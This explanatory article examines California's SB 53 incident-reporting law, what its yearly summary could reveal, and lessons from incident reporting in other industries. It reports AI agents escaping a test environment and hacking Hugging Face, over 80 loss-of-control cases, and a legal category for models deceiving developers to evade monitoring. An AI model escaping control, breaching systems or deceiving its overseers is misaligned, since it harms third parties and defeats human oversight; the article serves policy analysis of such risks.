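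Other states have followed California. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, building on California's law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A longer version of Wei and Heim's (2025) study, written before the act passed, lists the New York bill among those that would make companies report certain incidents. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law requiring outside safety auditors. Starting in 2027, California's law will also produce an aggregate safety report, a yearly summary of incidents.

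### What developers must tell California

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

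Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.
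- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the last category covers events that harmed nobody. A company would not have to report the theft of its best model if no one was hurt. The same law has a wider definition for whistleblowers, which includes thefts of model weights that lead to a loss of property.

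The computing threshold leaves another gap because it measures the computation a developer used rather than what the model can do. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computation would not have to report that model's failures, though the law encourages it to. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report an incident, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for them.

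The public will see very little of this information. California's public records law doesn't apply to the reports, and members of the public can also submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office of Emergency Services must send a yearly summary to the Legislature and the governor, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) expected the summary to show more clearly how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not which models pose the danger.

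SB 53 also requires some of the risk reporting that developers used to do voluntarily. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that rates a risk "very low" and turns out to be wrong has therefore not automatically broken the law.

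### Whether the attack on Hugging Face would count

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage, so it probably falls outside the first three categories. It might belong in the fourth, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself, as well as breaking into another company, and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could plausibly argue that it did not.

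In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on extending the definition to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI had asked in August for a stronger law, under which developers would monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security.

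In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies, and most may have been minor. But if few or none met SB 53's definition, the state's first summary could show almost no incidents for a year in which OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80.

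### What a low count would mean

Suppose the first summary covers a year and contains no incidents. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate and developers report every one, the true average could still be as high as about three a year, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, applied to a year instead of a set of tests. If developers report only a fraction of incidents, the limit is three divided by that fraction.

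| Share of reportable incidents that reach the state | Highest yearly average compatible with a count of zero |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |

Even the last row covers only events that meet the law's definition. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are usually much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it were 300, a record of only harmful incidents would leave out 300 near misses for each incident it included.

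A low count can also come from poor monitoring. The 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, so a failure that nobody notices has no reporting deadline. Newsom's order mentions AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore report very different numbers, and the one that searched its logs more carefully would look worse.

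The summary will not identify developers. If nine of ten listed incidents came from one company, a hospital choosing between models would not know to avoid it, and more careful developers would share the blame. Anonymity will do little to hide the developer in a famous case such as the attack on Hugging Face, which readers could recognise from a brief description.

### What a rising count would mean

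An increase from two incidents one year to six the next would be weak evidence that the underlying rate had changed, though it would easily make a headline. If the rate stayed the same and eight incidents occurred over the two years, six or more would fall in the second year about one time in seven.

As with any incident count, a larger rise could reflect more use of AI, greater danger per use or better reporting. California's summary will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the last summary, whenever they happened, so the count could also jump because staff cleared a backlog. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, and reviewing more of the public's reports would also raise the total.

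The state's count could also fall without incidents becoming rarer, because SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require developers to report anything to California. As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

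A new definition of a reportable incident may change the yearly total the most. In November the governor's panel of four experts recommended wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. If they add loss-of-control incidents to the definition and companies report cases like OpenAI's 80, the total could go from near zero to dozens without any increase in danger. The state could prevent people from mistaking that rise for greater danger by publishing the count under both definitions for a year or two.

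The office could make the summary more informative without a new law. Each report must already give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The office could count incidents by the year they occurred, their legal category and whether they involved internal use.

It has no comparable information about exposure. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure could serve as a rough measure of exposure for agents working inside those companies.

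### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems both help an industry learn from its failures and hold companies responsible for them. People describe their mistakes more freely to someone who can't punish them, but a regulator needs names and evidence to punish a company.

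The usual solution is to require companies to report serious harm to a regulator and let workers voluntarily report near misses to someone else. Aviation has the most admired voluntary system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

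The same design failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 US companies joined NASA's confidential system for reporting close calls, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A similar system for AI could fail too. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. They add that the industry has almost no labour unions, whereas unions help the FAA run another of its voluntary schemes.

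Voluntary reports also make poor statistics. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, and having an independent board investigate the worst cases. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for US transport. It has no power to regulate, which makes companies more willing to cooperate, according to Wei and Heim.

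California's reporting system under SB 53 is closer to the mandatory kind. Although an emergency agency receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that sent it. It also has no separate, protected system for near misses.

### More reports without more harm

Recorded incidents can rise while harm falls, because a duty to report may make companies more careful. The clearest evidence in Wei and Heim's review comes from Kesari (2023), which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Such laws probably put more breaches on record, so anyone who looked only at the number of reports could have concluded that data security was getting worse. Kesari instead measured complaints, which came from consumers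 rather than from the companies that had to report.

Examples from medicine and aviation show how much better reporting alone can raise a count. In US hospitals, better recording between two federal reviews could have multiplied the count of harm events several times. A study described in the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. At that rate, better reporting can add at most 10% to the count, and any larger increase must come from more flights, more collisions per flight or chance.

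The FAA achieved such complete coverage partly by collecting reports from many sources. At least ten systems besides the main one contributed to its wildlife database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. Information about AI incidents may be equally scattered, because the developer, the company using the model and the person harmed may each know only part of what happened.

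### Why a duty to report is not enough

Companies have used vague rules to avoid reporting. When it was unclear which documents about safety defects car makers had to give NHTSA, some denied that defects existed or answered in confusing language. One later recalled its cars for the problem NHTSA had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

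SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives AI developers similar room for argument. The law's penalty is also small compared with what a company might lose by admitting a serious failure. If a developer thought the state had a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000. The other consequences of getting caught may deter developers more. California is suing OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

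Omitting an incident from a report is much riskier for a company when outsiders have evidence of it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, so the attack might have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing. But when a model deceives its developer on the company's own computers, no outside victim can report it. The state then depends on the developer to detect the deception and report it honestly, or on an employee to disclose it. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, and the November panel wants to extend it to contractors and former employees.

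A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required both the yearly incident summary and annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law kept the summary but dropped the audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a public register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. His order raises the question of whether the state should also place auditors inside the largest developers' laboratories.

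### Objections and replies

Industry's most common objection is cost. When SB 53 passed, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). This objection is weak against incident reports in particular, because the law requires only a short, plain statement about events that should be extremely rare, and few startups can afford to train a model above the threshold. The objection would be stronger if the state required a report of every near miss within 48 hours.

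Conflicting rules are a more serious problem. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which burdens companies and makes the data hard to combine. If every state wrote its own definition of an AI incident, developers would do more paperwork and readers would still have no usable national count. SB 53's provision for accepting an equivalent federal rule would help, but Congress would first have to pass one.

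Developers also worry about trade secrets, and the Legislature feared that some details could endanger the public. Both are good reasons to keep confidential how an agent broke through a security system, but not to hide how many incidents happened, how many people were hurt or how long a developer took to notice. Those facts would rarely help a competitor or an attacker, and they are the ones a regulator or buyer most needs.

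Fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect an opponent's lawyers to read them. Legal protection for reports of near misses would be a reasonable way to learn about them, since nobody was harmed. Protecting reports of deaths and injuries would be much harder to justify, because victims might lose the evidence they need.

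The OpenAI case shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it. The incident count Bonta cited when he announced the lawsuit came from OpenAI. The company replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta says that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company lacks transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both complaints could be fair. A rival that has disclosed fewer incidents may be safer than OpenAI, or it may have looked for them less carefully.

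Auditors could help distinguish developers that have few incidents from those that report few by estimating how many incidents each developer fails to report. Suppose an auditor searches a random sample of a developer's logs and finds 20 reportable incidents, of which the developer had reported 5. This suggests that the developer reports about 25% of its incidents, so an official count of 40 would imply about 160 real ones. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 80 to 460, but a reader would still learn far more from that range than from the count alone. Such estimates would also make a developer that reported 40 of its 45 incidents look better than one that reported 10 of 100.

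The auditors would have to be independent for this to work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The governor's panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting them hire their own.
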